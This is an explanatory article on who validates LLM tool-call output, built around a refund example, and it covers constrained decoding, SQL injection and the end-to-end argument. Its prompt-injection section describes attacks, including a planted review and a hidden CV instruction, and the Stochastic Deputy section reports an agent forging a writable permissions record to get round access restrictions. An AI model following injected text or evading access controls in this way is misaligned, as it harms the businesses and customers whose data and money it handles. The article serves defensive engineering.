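# When model outputs become machine inputs: who is responsible for validating them

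## How model text comes to drive databases, APIs and programs

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a chat window, a person reads that text, but in many other products another program, the *receiving program*, parses it, stores it in a database or runs it as code, and a person may never see it. *Structured output* is model text in a form that a program can parse, such as JSON (a notation for named fields and their values), SQL (a language for querying databases) or source code. A *tool call* is structured output that names a function for a program to execute and gives its arguments.

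Take a shop with a support assistant on its website. A customer has placed order 1042, worth 500 dollars in all, and writes that one item, priced at 40 dollars, arrived broken. The model behind the assistant emits this line:

`{"action":"refund","order_id":"1042","amount":40.00}`

A program at the shop then pays the money back. Between the complaint and the payment, the text passes through software written by several organisations, any of which could check it or leave the checking to the next.

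### From the customer's message to the payment

The shop's application developer assembles the prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message, perhaps some retrieved text such as earlier emails, and a description of the refund tool. That description includes a *schema*, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and values an output may have. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, tool definitions go into the system message, in a syntax the company trained the model on. The model therefore receives everything as one sequence of tokens, though the shop wrote only some of it.

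The model provider, the company that trained the model, controls how likely a good tool call is. *How tool use works* says that Anthropic optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with the company's published schemas for common tools, such as running shell commands. Claude therefore calls those tools more reliably than custom equivalents. This training does not cover a custom tool such as one shop's refund function.

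An inference engine runs the model and turns its raw tokens into a tool call. The provider operates the engine for a closed model. If the model's weights are downloadable, the shop or a hosting company can operate it, often with open-source software such as vLLM. vLLM's *Tool Calling* documentation describes two methods. In the first, the engine constrains the model's output to the schema, which guarantees a call that parses, "not a high-quality one". In the second, the model generates freely and a parser extracts tool calls from the text, but the arguments are occasionally malformed. When the model can choose between prose and a tool call, vLLM uses the second method unless the developer has marked at least one tool as strict.

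The provider's API then passes the call to the shop's software. In OpenAI's account, the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends back the result and receives a final answer. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." It also says that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that customers define and run themselves. Web search and code execution are exceptions. Anthropic's servers run them, so the application normally sees these calls only after they have run, too late to stop them.

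Many developers put a framework, a library that connects a model to tools and data, between the API and their own code. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three such toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In the first two, the library looks up the function that the model named and runs it with the model's arguments, typically after checking their types. By default, none of the three checks whether the particular values are allowed, but a developer can add such a check or a pause for human approval.

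The shop's own code then looks up order 1042 in the database, finds the matching card charge, converts 40.00 dollars to 4000 cents and calls the payment service. Only the shop has the record of who is logged in, what that person bought and what each item cost.

The payment service runs its own checks. According to Stripe's *Create a refund* reference page, a refund must be for an existing charge, and the amount must be a positive integer in the smallest currency unit, no greater than the unrefunded part of that charge. The money goes back to the card originally charged.

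### Three failures of the refund

Suppose first that the model writes `"amount":"forty"`. This output is malformed because the schema requires a number and the field holds a word. Usually some program along the way raises an error, but the mistake can also go undetected. In JavaScript, multiplying "forty" by 100 yields NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check for amounts above the limit doesn't flag it. Mellafe Zuvic found a similar bug in an early prototype of a tool built to police agents' payments. Dropping the unreadable field is no safer, since a Stripe refund request with no amount refunds the whole charge, which here is 500 dollars instead of 40.

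Now suppose that the model misplaces a decimal point and writes 400.00, with no attack involved. The output is *schema-valid*, meaning that it conforms to the schema, but it is not *task-correct*, because the amount is wrong. Stripe's cap does not stop the error, because 400 dollars is less than the 500 on the charge. If the customer had bought only the broken item, the cap would have blocked the payment, so whether the payment service catches this error depends on what else the customer bought.

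In the third case, an attacker writes the message. They include another customer's order number, 2077, and a story about why it needs a refund, and the model emits a well-formed refund call for that order. The order exists and the amount is valid. Stripe refunds the original card, so the attacker profits only if an accomplice placed order 2077, but the shop loses the money either way. A tool that accepts a destination account as an argument is worse, because the attacker can enter their own account.

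*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) retells a public report of a lookup failure close to this third kind. A chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a database query without checking who was asking. The order numbers were predictable, with a fixed prefix and six digits, so an outsider was able to guess them and obtain other customers' email addresses and shipping details.

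### SQL injection and parameterised queries

The shop's lookup of order 1042 opens an older hole as well. A careless developer might build the query by pasting the model's value between quotation marks:

`SELECT charge_id FROM orders WHERE order_id = '1042'`

If the value is `1042' OR '1'='1`, its first quotation mark ends the order number early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the query now matches every order in the table. This is called *SQL injection*, where input meant as data is run as part of a command. A schema that requires only a string does not prevent it, because the malicious value is a string.

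A *parameterised query* prevents SQL injection. The developer writes `WHERE order_id = ?`, the database receives that command first, and the value arrives separately to fill the placeholder, so the database never interprets the value as SQL. In an example from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1` as a name, and the database searches for a user with that name. MySQL, a widely used database, has supported parameterised queries since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from two US agencies, CISA and the FBI. Yet attackers had just used a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product against thousands of organisations, which prompted the alert.

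Parameterised queries have two limits that matter for model output. First, they don't block order 2077, because it is an ordinary value in the right place. The OWASP cheat sheet warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to access but the attacker is not. Second, they work only if the developer wrote the command. Some products let the model write the entire query, so a request to dump the users table becomes `SELECT * FROM users`, which has no placeholder. For such products, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend read-only database accounts, lists of permitted tables and a program that parses each query and rejects destructive ones. LangChain's tutorial on SQL agents tells developers to keep database permissions as narrow as possible, and adds that this will reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

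### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or leave it where the system will later pick it up, such as in an email, a web page or a product review (indirect injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

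David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. A parameterised query enforces a database's boundary between commands and values, but a language model has no such boundary because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by filtering suspicious input, marking which passages are data, or choosing a model whose training favours the developer's instructions. Even so, David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

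Tests support both parts of that view, the lower odds and the missing guarantee. In April 2026 Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models behind a mock ticket site. The system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, but a planted review claimed that an internal administrative address had been added to the list. Five models never fetched the forbidden page. The stricter prompt cut successful attacks on GPT-oss 120B from five in ten to none, but raised them on Llama 3.3 70B from six in ten to all ten. Mellafe Zuvic reports a larger test of 27 models, which measured how often each attempted an unauthorised call when the hostile text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average was 19% for 15 flagship models and 60% for 12 cheaper ones. Mellafe Zuvic infers that high-volume products tend to run on cheaper models. If so, a shop's support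 assistant is probably among the more exposed systems.

### The confused deputy

An injected instruction would do little harm if the model's output carried no authority. The shop's assistant can refund any order because the shop gave its software a key to the payment account. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf.

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the operating system saw that the compiler had permission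 to write to it, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which applied to which file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the confused deputy as a case where an agent (a model equipped with tools) accesses a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. The refund of order 2077 fits this definition because the assistant is authorized to issue it but the customer in the chat has no right to it. The definition fits less well when the logged-in user is innocent and the hostile text came from a third party, since that user may be entitled to the resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this situation as typical of agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email, the model chooses actions probabilistically,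 and authority passes through a chain of people and services, so the last service in the chain can verify the caller's credential but not where the request originated.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, measured what happens when a service checks only the credential. Their service held data for many separate business customers, and an agent's credential could cover several of them. The service took a customer identifier from the model and confirmed that the credential covered that customer. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext for reading another customer's data, it tried 26 times, and the service answered every request. The check worked as designed, but it did not test whether the task called for the data. When the researchers removed the identifier from the tool and had the server derive it from the credential, the model could no longer use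 the tool to request another customer's data. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent bypassed the tool by forging a record of its own permissions that the test setup had left writable. For accuracy, OpenAI similarly advises developers whose application already has the order number to offer the model a `submit_refund()` function with no order argument and let the code fill it in.

### Where a check can sit, and two meanings of "responsible"

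Checks can act at three points. While the model generates the output, *constrained decoding* blocks, at each step, every token that would break the schema. When the output arrives, *schema validation* tests the finished text and rejects it or triggers a retry if it fails. When a program acts on the output, permissions determine which actions are allowed, and a *sandbox* limits which files, networks and processes running code can reach.

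Who is able to catch an error depends on the information at each step.

| Step | Who controls it | "forty" | 400.00 for 40.00 | Order 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Model provider, or whoever hosts the model | Yes, if it enforces the schema | Only if the schema caps the amount and the engine enforces the cap | No |
| Framework | Its maintainers; the developer configures it | Usually, by checking types | Not by default | Not by default |
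| Shop's code | Application developer | Yes | Yes, against the item's price | Yes, against the logged-in customer |
| Payment service | Payment company | Yes, if the word arrives unconverted | Only above what is left on the charge | No |

The shop's records also can't show whether the item really arrived broken, so the shop needs a photograph, a person to check, or a willingness to take small losses.

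"Responsible" can mean being able to catch an error or having to answer for it by repaying the customer, repairing the product, or facing a regulator or a court. Documents on this subject shift between the two meanings. vLLM's statement that callers are responsible for handling tool calls assigns them a task. CISA and the FBI use the second meaning when they ask senior executives at software makers to take accountability for their customers' security, even though a programmer writes the parameterised query.

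The two meanings can apply to different people even inside one company. Hardy asked who was to blame for the lost billing file and found that the code for saving debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. A refund function can become wrong in the same way. While only trained staff called it, it didn't need to check whose order it was refunding, and the person who later connected a model to it may never have read the code.

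## What constrained decoding guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Constrained decoding is the earliest check on the shop's refund. If it works, the model never produces a call with the amount "forty", so the shop's code has no malformed call to catch. OpenAI offers the method as Structured Outputs, and its guide lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit. OpenAI also tells developers there to handle several cases in which the output does not match the schema, and both statements follow from how the method works.

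### From schema to mask

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Llama 3.1 models, for example, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Without constraints, the engine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

The engine first compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. A finite automaton is enough for a flat object such as the refund, and each state stands for a position in the object, such as "inside the order number". Other schemas are recursive, like the example in OpenAI's guide that describes a web page as elements containing further elements of the same kind. These require a *context-free grammar*, whose rules can refer to each other and to themselves, and a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record which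 brackets are still open.

Then, at every step, the engine works out the current state and allows a token only if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is the *mask*, scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1 again, and draws from them. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

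q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and q(v) = 0 if it is not

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v given the text so far, and Z is the sum of p over all allowed tokens. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the customer are 0.5 for `Sure`, 0.2 for `I`, 0.24 for `{"` and 0.06 for `{`. Only the last two can begin a JSON object, so Z is 0.3. After masking, `{"` has probability 0.8 and `{` has 0.2.

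The next table shows the refund object at six positions, assuming the schema fixes the action to "refund", makes the order number a string and the amount a number, and allows no other fields or extra spaces.

| Output so far | Allowed next, for example | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Sure`, `I` |
| `{"action":"` | `ref`, `refund` | `delete` |
| `{"action":"refund","order_id":"` | `104`, `207`, almost any text | a raw line break |
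| the same, then `1042","amount":` | `4`, `40`, `-` | `"`, `forty` |
| the same, then `40` | `.`, `0`, `}` | `dollars`, `,"` |
| the same, then `.00}` | the end-of-output token | everything else |

The mask blocks `forty`, but after `40` it allows either a decimal point or another zero, so `400.00` is as valid as `40.00`. JSON's number format also allows `-40` and `4e3` (4,000), unless the schema sets a minimum and a maximum.

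### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A JSON grammar uses symbols such as the quotation mark, the comma and the brace. A model's tokens are made by merging characters that often occur together, so they need not match those symbols. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, one token may span several grammar symbols or only part of one.

*LLGuidance* (Moskal, Nori and colleagues) shows how a Llama tokenizer splits a short JSON object with two fields into twelve tokens. One of them, `","`, closes a string, separates two fields and opens the name of the next field. To decide whether that token fits the grammar, the engine has to check its three characters in order, and it may leave one grammar rule and enter another along the way.

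A simpler engine could forbid such tokens and make the model produce the quotation mark, the comma and the second quotation mark as separate tokens. The text would be the same, but in training it almost always appeared as the merged token, so the unusual split can change the probabilities of what follows. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) reports that the grammar mode of Outlines, an early open-source library, had this restriction, and that the restriction could change which output ranked best. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) argues for "minimally invasive" constraints, which enforce the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's usual tokens. Newer engines match tokens byte by byte, so they can handle a token that starts or stops anywhere, even in the middle of a character.

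### How engines compute masks quickly

Testing 128,000 tokens against a grammar at every step would slow generation badly. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. The graphics processor spends that time computing the next probabilities, so a mask that the main processor finishes in time adds almost no delay.

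Outlines computes in advance which tokens are allowed in each state of a finite automaton, using the index that Willard and Louf (2023) describe in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*. For each state, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that lead to a state from which a valid ending is still reachable. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states this definition formally. During generation, the engine then only has to look up the mask. In a post written before its version 1, vLLM reported that compiling these automata added significantly to the wait for the first token, and that Outlines' mode for context-free grammars was much slower and occasionally crashed the engine. A complete index is also impossible for recursive grammars, because the parser's stack can grow without limit and so has infinitely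 many possible contents.

XGrammar precomputes whether a token is valid only when the answer does not depend on the stack. Inside a JSON string, the token `refund` is valid whatever surrounds the string, but the token `"]` closes the string and then an array, so it is valid only if the string is in an array. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that with a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1, at most 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens needed the whole stack to check. They cut that number to 120 by working out beforehand what text could follow each rule. During generation, the engine tests only these tokens against the stack and looks up the rest.

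Agents complicate this approach because each request may offer a different set of tools, sometimes hundreds, and the engine would have to compile a new grammar each time. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reuse the parts that grammars share and postpone much of the compilation until generation reaches the relevant state. They report compiling tool-calling grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines. Their engine can also let the model write free text until it emits a tag that opens a call to a particular tool. The engine then enforces that tool's schema, but in this mode it doesn't constrain whether the model makes a call.

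LLGuidance precomputes very little. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If a field takes only digits and `1e` fails, the engine drops `1e1` and `1e2` without testing them. A fast automaton handles most of the matching, and the slower grammar parser is used in 0.1 to 1% of token checks. Inside free strings, where nearly every token fits, the engine uses stored masks for large groups of tokens. Moskal and colleagues, who develop LLGuidance, report that it takes an average of about 50 microseconds per mask. They measured XGrammar at under 8 microseconds in half the cases, but at tens or hundreds of milliseconds when its precomputation suited the schema poorly. They also report that OpenAI had switched Structured Outputs to LLGuidance by May 2025.

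The choice of engine or the way a grammar is written should affect only speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars describing the same set of strings allow exactly the same tokens at every step, but the grammars can require very different amounts of computation. For the set of all strings of a's and b's, Alpay and Senturk give one grammar that needs constant computation per token and another whose computation, in an engine that keeps every possible parse, grows with the square of the text's length.

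### The guarantee and its conditions

Alpay and Senturk also prove the guarantee itself: if generation ends by itself, with the end-of-output token, the output belongs to the grammar's language. The empty text at the start can grow into a valid output, and each allowed token preserves that property by definition. The engine allows the end token only when the text is already complete.

Generation can stop before the output is complete. If it reaches the token limit after `"amount":40`, the refund object has no closing brace and is not valid JSON. This can happen even with a generous limit, because JSON permits any amount of white space between symbols, so the constraint lets the model keep adding spaces until it reaches the limit. OpenAI warns that this may happen in its older JSON mode, which enforces JSON but no particular schema, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. A content filter can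 also stop the output partway. A safety refusal arrives in a separate field and need not follow the schema. The API marks all these cases, but the shop's code has to check for them.

The guarantee also covers only the schema features that the engine enforces. OpenAI supports a subset of JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data, and returns an error if a developer requests strict enforcement of a schema outside that subset. The subset is smaller for fine-tuned models, so a developer using one can't set a maximum amount or a pattern for the order number. When vLLM first added XGrammar, the integration could not handle patterns or numeric ranges inside JSON, and vLLM used Outlines when it detected that XGrammar was insufficient. An engine that ignored the maximum without returning an error would be worse, because the refund would seem guaranteed to be below the cap even if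 it was 4,000 dollars.

Finally, the theorem is about an algorithm, and the program the shop runs may not implement it correctly. In vLLM's tests, a third engine, lm-format-enforcer, failed to enforce correct output in some cases with long contexts. Only a check on the finished text would catch such a fault.

Even a perfect engine enforces only the schema as written, and the schema may leave out the right answer. If the refund object is the only permitted output and a customer asks about opening hours, the model must still produce a refund object. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests instructing it to return empty parameters in that case. A sample grammar from Moskal and colleagues solves the problem more directly by permitting a refusal sentence as an alternative to the object. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*,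 describes the same problem in choosing between tools, where the model cannot decline if the grammar lists the tools' names but not "None". Lee also describes another team's finding that a JSON schema stopped some open-weight models from calling tools at all, because the compiled automaton forbade the bracket that opens a tool call in every state.

### Why masking differs from sampling valid outputs

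Masking removes invalid outputs, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones, because it allows any token that can still lead to a valid ending, however improbable that ending is.

Take a model whose first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model produces a valid ending with probability 0.01, and after B with probability 0.9. If the developer let the model write freely and threw away every invalid output, the survivors would be:

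- starting with A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- starting with B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The two valid outputs have a combined probability of 0.099, and the one starting with A accounts for 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, of that. Masking allows both tokens at the first step, so the engine picks A 90% of the time and then forces an ending to which the model gave a probability of 1%. An engine that always takes the most probable token picks A every time, although the valid output starting with B is ten times as probable as the one starting with A.

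The *feasible mass* is the probability that the model gives to valid continuations. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single step, where it equals Z in the masking formula. For whole outputs it is 0.099 here. In both cases, its negative logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Keeping only valid outputs multiplies the probability of each by 1/0.099, so the divergence from the original model is -ln 0.099, or about 2.31. No method that produces only valid outputs can have a smaller divergence.

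Masking produces a larger divergence from the original model. It changes nothing at the first token, so Z is 1 and that step adds zero. The next step adds -ln 0.01 = 4.61 after A and -ln 0.9 = 0.11 after B. Since masking chooses A nine times in ten, the average is about 4.16. The extra 1.84 comes from choosing the first token without regard to what follows it.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the difference between the two on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is 0.81 for the A/B example. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, it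 was between 0.17 and 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it was 0.996, but the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string unaided. A shop whose prompt describes the refund object clearly should see a smaller distance, because valid endings are then likely after every allowed token.

Nie and colleagues also show that the bias remains under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Engineers call this technique lossless because it reproduces the large model's distribution, but with a mask in place it reproduces the masked distribution.

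### Grammar-aligned decoding

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the task of producing only valid outputs while preserving the model's relative probabilities for them. In their example, the prompt asks Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string that ends in 1. Without masking, it produces one about 90% of the time. The grammar accepts 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs end in 1, because once the engine picks 0 as the first digit, it can only produce 00000.

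The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from there without constraints, would end with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance *expected future grammaticality*. In the A/B example it is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the correct 9%. Calculating it for a real model and grammar takes a great deal of computation. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars in general the exact calculation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

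Park and colleagues therefore estimate the chance by repeated sampling, with an algorithm called ASAp. It starts like ordinary masking, assuming that every allowed token will lead to valid output. After each sample, it lowers its estimates by the probability that the mask removed. In the A/B example, a first sample starting with A shows that only 0.01 of the probability after A leads to valid output. A's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.009 while B's is still 0.1, so the next sample starts with A about 8% of the time. Once a sample has also started with B, the figure is the correct 9%.

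Real grammars have many more branches, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each kind of error before it can allow for it. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) generated test scripts for the SQLite database. Without constraints, only 2 of 500 attempts produced valid scripts. After 100 samples, ASAp's output was still further from the target distribution than that of plain masking. Their method starts from a masked output, cuts it at a random point, generates a new ending under the mask, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions. Every intermediate version is valid, and the distribution approaches the target with more rounds.

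These methods all need several generations for one prompt. A support assistant generates only one answer to each message, and Park and colleagues say that no method can do better than masking with a single sample. *GrammarRL* (2026) shifts the extra computation to training, using reinforcement learning to fit the model to the grammar so that it needs only one pass in use. On two of its tasks it scored higher than sampling methods that generate ten times as much text.

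Matching the model's proportions also doesn't help when the feasible mass is low on every branch. Reddy and colleagues ask a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer with only a JSON object. Masking forces the opening brace and the field name, which the model had given very little probability, and the model then fills in 27, an intermediate result, instead of the correct answer, 14. Exact conditioning would force the same opening, so it would probably give the same result. Reddy and colleagues instead let the model write an unconstrained draft, then generate the JSON under the mask with the draft in view. The draft makes the required tokens likely before the engine enforces them, and it also raised accuracy in their tests.

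### What a fixed grammar cannot check

Grammar-aligned decoding preserves the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs, even when they are wrong. If the model mistakenly gives 400.00 a higher probability than 40.00, so does a perfectly aligned sampler. A fixed schema also can't prevent errors that depend on who is logged in. It allows the same strings for every user, so it can't restrict the output to order 1042 for one user and order 2077 for another.

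The developer can narrow the gap by building a new schema for each request. After login, the shop's code looks up the customer's orders and lists only those order numbers as permitted values (OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 in a schema). It can also cap the amount at the item's price. The engine then blocks order 2077 during generation. But the shop's code has done the checking, and the engine only enforces the result. The list can also go out of date if an employee refunds order 1042 between the lookup and the payment.

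Free strings are also difficult to constrain safely. Requiring four digits in the order number would exclude the SQL injection value `1042' OR '1'='1`. But the pattern for a customer's surname has to allow apostrophes, because names such as O'Brien contain them. An apostrophe can do harm if the receiving program does not use a parameterised query, and the grammar cannot control that.

When the model writes the whole query, a grammar can limit that query to reading from the orders table. But `SELECT * FROM orders` satisfies that grammar and returns every customer's orders.

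## Arguments from software design about where a check belongs

An inference engine cannot check whether the customer in the chat placed order 2077, so some later program must. Engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about which program should do such checks. Much of that argument concerned programs that fail in the same way until someone fixes them, but a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and a stranger's text can steer it.

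### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, software may miscopy it, memory may fail, the network may drop or alter packets, and either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these five threats. The copying program therefore has to compare checksums (short numbers calculated from the file's contents) from both ends and start again if they differ. With that check in place, a better network reduces retries but doesn't make the result more correct. They conclude that only the application at the end points has the knowledge to carry out some functions completely, though partial versions in lower layers, such as the network, can still improve performance.

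In the refund example, constrained decoding corresponds to the reliable network. It prevents the model from writing "forty" as the amount, but the shop's code must still compare the amount with the item's price and the order with the customer. Constrained decoding can still improve performance a lot. If an agent makes 50 tool calls in a row and each has a 2% chance of being malformed, all 50 will be well formed only 36% of the time.

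Saltzer and colleagues describe application programmers at MIT who mistook a lower-level check for a complete one. The network verified each packet's checksum on every hop between gateways, so the programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway held it in memory. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million, which corrupted an operating system's source files that people repeatedly sent through it. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. A developer makes the same mistake by reading in OpenAI's guide that there is no need to validate formatting and concluding that the output needs no validation at all.

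Duplicate calls are another case. Suppose the refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, and the model emits the call again. Both calls are valid, and the 80-dollar refund is well below the 500-dollar charge. A network can discard duplicates that it creates itself, but it treats a request that an application sends twice as two different messages. Only the shop's code can link both calls to the same broken item.

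Deciding which program counts as the "end" takes some judgement, and Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, so the network may as well pass on damaged packets. Accuracy along the way matters more for a recorded message, because the listener can't ask for a repeat. Similarly, a person reading a chat can ask about an unclear answer, but a database storing an amount has no way to do this. In the refund example, the payment service comes last, but the shop is the end for this purpose because it holds the order records.

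The threats to the file are all accidents, and retrying is a sensible response to rare accidents. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark recognised in a 2000 follow-up paper that the internet now had many users, such as spammers, who might not act in others' interests. Such users can exploit retries. Suppose the shop asks a second model whether each refund looks legitimate, and that model wrongly approves one hostile request in 100, independently each time. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Code that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer gives the same answer on every attempt, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying. Against a hostile user, the check at the end should therefore also be deterministic wherever the shop's records allow it.

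### Complete mediation and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, starts from the problem of hostile users. Its principle of *complete mediation* requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. To do this, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect, because the authority may have changed since. The shop does this when it writes a list of permitted order numbers into the schema at login, so its code should look up the order again before it pays.

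Identifying the source is the hard part with a model. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authority a *principal* and treat it as the unit of accountability. For the payment service, the principal behind the refund of order 2077 is the shop, so the service can check every request and still pay the refund. If the shop's code looks up the order under the logged-in customer's authority, the request fails. The shop's code has to take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model.

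*Least privilege* means that every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine if a privilege is misused. The principle suits a probabilistic producer because nobody has to predict the error. A limit of 50 dollars per automatic refund stops the refund with the misplaced decimal point, and would stop any other mistake that produced the same amount. For larger sums, the shop could add what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *prescript*, a rule that must be followed before access is allowed, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

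The difficulty is defining the job. A support assistant's job includes refunds, so even the minimum privileges it needs let it refund a customer who lies about a broken item. A general office agent is harder to restrict because its tasks depend on requests made after the developer sets its permissions. The developer has to either grant broad access in advance or have the agent ask a person each time it needs more.

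### Design by contract

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, objects to checking everything everywhere. Redundant checks make software more complicated, which creates more places for bugs, which invites more checks. Meyer would have each routine state a *precondition*, which the caller must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the routine then guarantees. This works like a commercial contract in which a client pays a courier 100 francs to deliver a package of at most 5 kilograms within four hours, and the courier need not deal with heavier packages. Each condition is one party's responsibility, so a routine should never test for its own precondition. If a call violates the precondition, the bug is in the caller.

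*ET*, a tutorial for Eiffel, the programming language built on Meyer's ideas, includes a `deposit` routine similar to the refund example. Its precondition is that the sum is not negative. A `refund` routine in this style would have two preconditions, that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount does not exceed the item's price. It would then pay the refund without checking either condition itself.

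Relying on the caller to meet the precondition is dangerous if the caller is a model. Meyer assumes "honest parties" and callers that someone can debug. When an ordinary program passes a bad value, its author can find the faulty line and correct it. A model that writes 400.00 instead of 40.00 once in a thousand calls has no such line, and an attacker may be trying to make the error more frequent. Huisman raises the general problem in *Design by Contract*, a set of university lecture slides, by asking whether the caller can be trusted. If the caller ignores the precondition, the routine no longer guarantees anything.

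According to the Eiffel tutorial, contracts govern relations between two software modules, not between a module and a person or an external device, and developers should test user input with ordinary conditional statements. A model is software, but a stranger can influence its output, so the shop should treat that output as user input and test it the same way. This matters in practice because the tutorial also advises developers to turn off most or all contract monitoring when they release a finished system. If a precondition were the only check between the model and the payment, turning off monitoring would disable it.

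Contracts remain useful behind the boundary. Once the shop's code has verified the order and the amount, internal routines can rely on them without checking again, as long as nothing changes in between. In Meyer's example of a change, several processors share a queue. One checks that the queue has room, but another fills it before the first can insert its item. Similarly, two support sessions could both find order 1042 unrefunded and refund it, unless the database locks the order from the check until the payment.

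Written preconditions also help whoever connects a model to old code. The Eiffel tutorial attributes the 500-million-dollar crash of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to the incorrect reuse of a module from Ariane 4, and warns against reusing code without a documented contract. The refund function that only trained staff used to call carries the same risk if nobody wrote down what the staff checked.

### The robustness principle and broken JSON

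Some developers run malformed model output through a program that repairs it, adding missing brackets and quotation marks, before other code uses it. This follows an old rule of internet engineering, the *robustness principle*: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, find its earliest form in a specification of the Internet Protocol, next to an admission that people might interpret the specification differently. They agree that software should withstand defects and attacks, but no longer consider it good practice in all cases to tolerate unexpected input. Some engineers have taken this tolerance as far as acting on what the sender probably meant.

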